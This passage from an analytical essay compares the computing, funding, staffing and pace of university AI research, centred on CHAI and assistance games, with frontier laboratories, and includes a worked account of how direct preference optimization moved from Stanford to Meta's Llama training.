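or 19% a year. Two grants are a thin basis for a trend, and some money for CHAI came separately. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for the centre, buy computing time and hire a part-time administrator. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole sum would have rented 64 H100s for a year.

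Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At this rate, it would grow about 3,000-fold (5⁵) over a five-year grant. Epoch AI's 90% range of four to six times a year gives a five-year increase of about 1,000 to 7,800 times.

Comparing 3,000 with the growth of a grant exaggerates the difference, because the first is measured in operations and the second in dollars, and chips get cheaper for universities too. The table shows operations and dollars separately.

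| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI's main grant, in dollars | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 7.3 times |
| Computing that the grant could buy | 1.77 times | 18 times |
| Cost of the largest training runs, 2024 estimate | 2.4 times | 80 times |
| Cost of frontier training, 2026 estimate | 3.5 times | 525 times |
| Frontier training compute | 5 times | 3,125 times |

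*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower cost estimate, based on growth since 2016. Over five years, the growth factor for the dollar cost of frontier training is between 33 and 220 times that of CHAI's grant at its past rate. For training measured in operations, it is about 180 times. To keep up with costs that multiply by 3.5 each year, a grant of $2.39 million would have to reach $1.26 billion a year after five years.

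Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by using a bigger share of them or running for longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. But even at 2.5-fold a year, frontier training compute would grow 98-fold in five years, while the compute the grant could buy would grow 18-fold. The ratio between them would stop growing only if frontier growth fell to about 1.8-fold a year.

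### Doctorates and model releases

Students do much of the work in a university group, and they take years to train. The median US computer science doctorate completed in 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science and engineering. A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in less time, about two years.

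The best AI models change much faster than either. Epoch AI found that 17 models in turn led its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 42 times during one doctorate.

This comparison makes university research look slower than it is. Epoch AI counts any improvement as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The pace has also varied a lot, with GPT-4 keeping its lead for 352 days. And a doctorate contains several projects. *AssistanceZero* went from a workshop paper to a conference paper in about a year, which is equivalent to seven changes of leader.

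The theorems about CIRL still hold, as they did in 2016, however many new models are released. Experiments on language models become outdated sooner, because the newest model may no longer have the fault that the method corrects. Theory therefore suits a university's pace better than a race to improve the current best assistant, which is a reason for CHAI to keep working on theory.

### Causes of the gap

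Revenue is probably the most durable cause of the gap. A laboratory can earn income from a better model and spend it on more computing, while a university that publishes a better algorithm gets citations and perhaps a stronger grant application. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the global AI industry invested over $340 billion in 2021, while US government agencies gave academic AI research $1.5 billion. The ratio of more than 225 to 1 overstates the difference because it compares global industry with one country's government, but industry's total would still be larger after any plausible correction.

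The gap has not always existed. Until 2014, universities produced more of the notable machine learning models than companies did. In 2023, companies produced 51 and universities 15. Company spending could fall if customers stopped paying or investors lost confidence, but that would not give universities any more money.

Stuart Russell argued in February 2026 that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and its investors would replace its head (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). This is Russell's interpretation of what executives privately want, so it is weak evidence about their motives. If a company started a year with the same training compute as its rivals, and its compute grew 2.5-fold while theirs grew fivefold, it would end the year with half as much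 as they had. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the short leads since 2024 as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can hold back a model on its own. But giving up one release is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up growth while rivals continue. Competition seems less durable than revenue, because an enforceable agreement or a law could remove the pressure that Russell describes.

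Higher salaries in industry draw researchers away from universities. Klyman and colleagues put the average pay of a US computer science professor at $113,000 and that of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000. New AI doctorates were equally likely to enter universities or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to industry. Across AI research as a whole, the pay gap will last as long as the companies' revenue does, but a donor could largely close it for a field as small as assistance games. Paying each of the 23 researchers counted earlier an extra $222,000 would cost $5.1 million a year, though it would not give them a frontier model to work on.

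Closed weights are the cause least likely to last, because a company can release a model's weights whenever it chooses, and several already do. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up from three months in October 2025. A university that is willing to wait can therefore study models close to the frontier, but it still doesn't get the training pipeline or the records of what users said.

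### How DPO got from Stanford to Meta

Optimists reply that the spending gap doesn't matter much, because companies can read and use research from universities with smaller budgets. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a good test of this argument, since a small university team invented it and a large company soon used it.

The standard RLHF objective rewards an assistant for replies that the reward model scores highly, and penalises it for moving too far from the model it started as:

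maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, r is the reward model's score, π is the assistant and π_ref is the starting model. KL measures how much the two models' replies differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Companies usually optimised this objective with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that failed in Minecraft. PPO requires a separate reward model and new replies from the assistant throughout training.

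Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both. They started from a known result, that the best policy raises the probability of high-scoring replies by an exponential factor:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it means summing over every possible reply, which is far too expensive. Solving for the reward instead gives

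r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two replies' rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The team could therefore train the assistant directly on pairs of replies, with the loss

L = −log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

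where y_w is the reply that the rater preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Minimising this loss makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. It also gives the most weight to pairs that the assistant currently ranks the wrong way round.

The team tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue test was less conclusive because the team could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to outperform its base model and used a different method as a stand-in for PPO.

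All six researchers worked at Stanford. Their funding included a university seed grant, a grant from the US Navy's research office and a graduate fellowship. A Stanford centre provided part of the computing. They used open models and public preference data, including 170,000 dialogues. The idea was cheap to test partly because Anthropic, a frontier laboratory, had already released those dialogues for free.

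Fourteen months later, Meta described its use of DPO in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest in the Stanford experiments. Meta ran six rounds of post-training, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Its engineers also tried PPO and similar methods, but found that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better, especially on tests of instruction-following.

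Stanford's method worked, but Meta's engineers had to modify it to make it reliable in a much larger system. Preferred and rejected replies contain the same formatting marks, so the loss pushed the probability of those marks up and down at once. The engineers suspected that this made some models repeat themselves or stop abruptly, so they left the marks out of the loss. They also added a term to stop the preferred reply from becoming less likely, which can happen if the rejected reply's probability falls faster. They kept a separate reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies for fine-tuning.

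DPO's role at Meta later shrank. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public statements, lists only light DPO after a stage of online reinforcement learning. Meta had concluded that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could constrain a model too much. Other developers still rely on DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 16 to 32 H100s for DPO training of its 7-billion-parameter models, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI offers DPO to customers who want to adapt some of its models, but this does not show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind used it to train their own leading models. The precedent is therefore best documented for companies that publish their weights.

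### Scoring assistance games on the same conditions

Several features of DPO made it easy for a company to adopt. The table compares them with what the experiments on assistance games have shown so far.

| Condition | DPO | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the company's existing objective | Yes | No, the reward is the user's hidden goal over a whole interaction |
| Works with data the company already has | Yes, pairs of rated replies | Partly, since user records exist but the goals behind them are mostly unwritten |
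| Reduces the computing needed | Yes, it removes the reward model and the writing of new replies | No, it adds a user simulator and a judge |
| A university can test it on small models | Yes, up to 6 billion parameters | Yes, in Minecraft and with 3-billion-parameter assistants |
| Improves results the company already measures | Yes, especially following instructions | Partly, with gains in writing and editing but none clearly shown in mathematics or coding |
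| Fits into existing training software | Yes, as a new loss function | Partly, since standard reinforcement learning works once a simulator and judge exist |

DPO meets all six conditions, while assistance games meet one in full and three in part, so DPO's rapid adoption is a poor guide to how fast assistance games might spread. But the conditions are drawn from a single success, which is not enough to establish which of them are necessary. RLHF needed paid raters, an extra model and more computation than fine-tuning alone, but companies adopted it because it made their assistants much better. A large enough improvement could lead them to adopt assistance games too.

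The success of DPO also shows which kind of idea travels most easily. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it leaves untouched the fault that assistance games are meant to correct. In the chart example, seven in ten raters preferred a guess to a question, a difference in reward of 0.85. With β at 0.1, the value Meta used, full optimisation makes the guess about

exp(0.847 / 0.1) ≈ 4,800

times as likely relative to the question as it was in the starting model. A model that was equally likely to guess and to ask would almost never ask again.

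Researchers could use the same method to teach the opposite lesson. Zhang and colleagues base their labels on the whole exchange, and in the chart example those labels favour asking the question. A company could train on such pairs with its existing DPO software. It would not need to search over beliefs or run a simulator during training, though someone would still have to produce realistic later turns for the labels.

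### Remedies

Proposals for narrowing the gap differ greatly in size and in how far they have got.

| Remedy | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Over 10,000 H100s for academics | Available by December 2024 |
| US National AI Research Resource | Shared computing and cloud credits | Pilot since January 2024 |
| US federal spending on non-defence AI | $32 billion a year | Proposal by a national commission, taken up by a Senate working group |
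| Adapting closed models through a paid service | Includes GPT-4.1 mini | In use by outside researchers |
| A third of company AI research budgets for safety and ethics | About $4 billion a year at Anthropic | Proposal |
| Slower frontier development | – | Proposal |

Public computing would do the most to let universities run larger experiments. Klyman and colleagues point to the Swiss centre as a model. Its chips could produce about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at the useful rate assumed earlier, so the largest training run with a published estimate would occupy all of them for four years. No country's researchers will give up every other project for that. But retraining an open model with a trillion parameters takes about 200 H100s, and the Swiss system could run 50 such projects at once. By comparison, Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100s in 2023, and the University of Texas at Austin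 planned to buy 600.

The $32 billion proposal would be a huge increase for American researchers, but Klyman and colleagues calculate that it is less than 10% of what industry invests. A professor with a few students can't match the pace of a company team, so they also recommend larger groups from several disciplines and changes to how universities award credit and tenure. This would suit assistance games, which need theorists, software engineers and people who can study users. Grant programmes such as the UK-led Alignment Project could pay for some of those people. If the whole field spends $5 million a year, which is the upper estimate, even a modest fund could double the number of researchers.

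Companies can help at little cost by giving outsiders access to their models. For *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service. Each setting used 219 questions in two answer orders, or 438 preference pairs, repeated three times. The researchers could choose β and keep a copy of the model after each pass. A university could use the same service to test whether labels based on later turns in a conversation make a closed model ask better questions. But the training pairs compare only single replies, customers never see the weights, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the service.

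Grants from laboratories have a different drawback, because a group that relies on a company's money may hesitate to criticise its products. Klyman and colleagues recommend partnerships that open companies' computing and data to universities while protecting academic freedom.

Russell also co-signed a proposal that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. A third of the $11.9 billion that Anthropic is spending in a year on training, research and internal use is about $4 billion. One thousandth of that would nearly match the upper estimate for all research on assistance games. But the proposal would leave the money inside the companies, so it could speed up safety work without narrowing the gap between universities and laboratories. A company might also reasonably spend its third on monitoring or interpretability instead of assistance games.

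Slowing frontier development, as some people urged in 2026, would narrow the gap by limiting the laboratories' growth. In February, Russell told governments that letting companies take such risks was "a total dereliction of duty", according to Bove. But a slowdown would close the gap in computing very slowly. If the largest training run stayed at the last published size, 290 times what CHAI's yearly grant could rent, CHAI would need about ten years to catch up, assuming the grant kept growing at 19% a year and chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate. Equal budgets are not a realistic result, so the case for slowing down has to rest on what researchers could learn in the extra time.

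### Research by AI agents

AI agents that write code and run experiments could help small groups more than large ones, because small groups spend most of their money on people. *AssistanceZero* took an estimated $200,000 to $400,000 of researchers' time and at most about $5,400 of computing. If agents did 90% of the labour at negligible cost, the cost of a project with $300,000 of researchers' time and $5,400 of computing would fall from about $305,000 to $35,000. The cost of a project that spends half its budget on computing would fall by less than half, because the computing would cost as much as before.

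Rafailov and colleagues have already saved labour in this way, using GPT-4 to compare most of their summaries and checking its judgments against those of human volunteers. On the summaries from DPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. A small team could therefore run many more comparisons than its volunteers had time for. Open models are only about four months behind the frontier, so a university could also run capable agents on its own chips.

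Companies can use the same kind of help on a much larger scale. Meta's engineers used Llama models to produce over 2.7 million artificial examples for training Llama 3 to write code. At first, training the largest model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. The engineers solved this by running and testing the programs and sending errors back to the model to fix. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after this process. A laboratory with more chips can generate and check more work, and it can use its new models before outsiders can.

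Agents would also turn an advantage in computing into an advantage in labour. A company can hire only so many good researchers, which has kept the gap in staff much smaller than the gap in computing. If each agent needed one H100 full-time, CHAI's whole yearly grant would support 136 agents, while the half of OpenAI's compute that went to research at the end of 2025 would support 870,000.

The smaller number could still be very useful for assistance games. Agents could write simulators, repeat experiments on new models and search for faster algorithms, such as Malik and colleagues' modified update, though they could not supply records of how real people behave. If each agent did the work of one junior researcher, 136 of them would be nearly five times the 28 that CHAI lists now. The centre could get far more done, even as its share of all AI research shrank.
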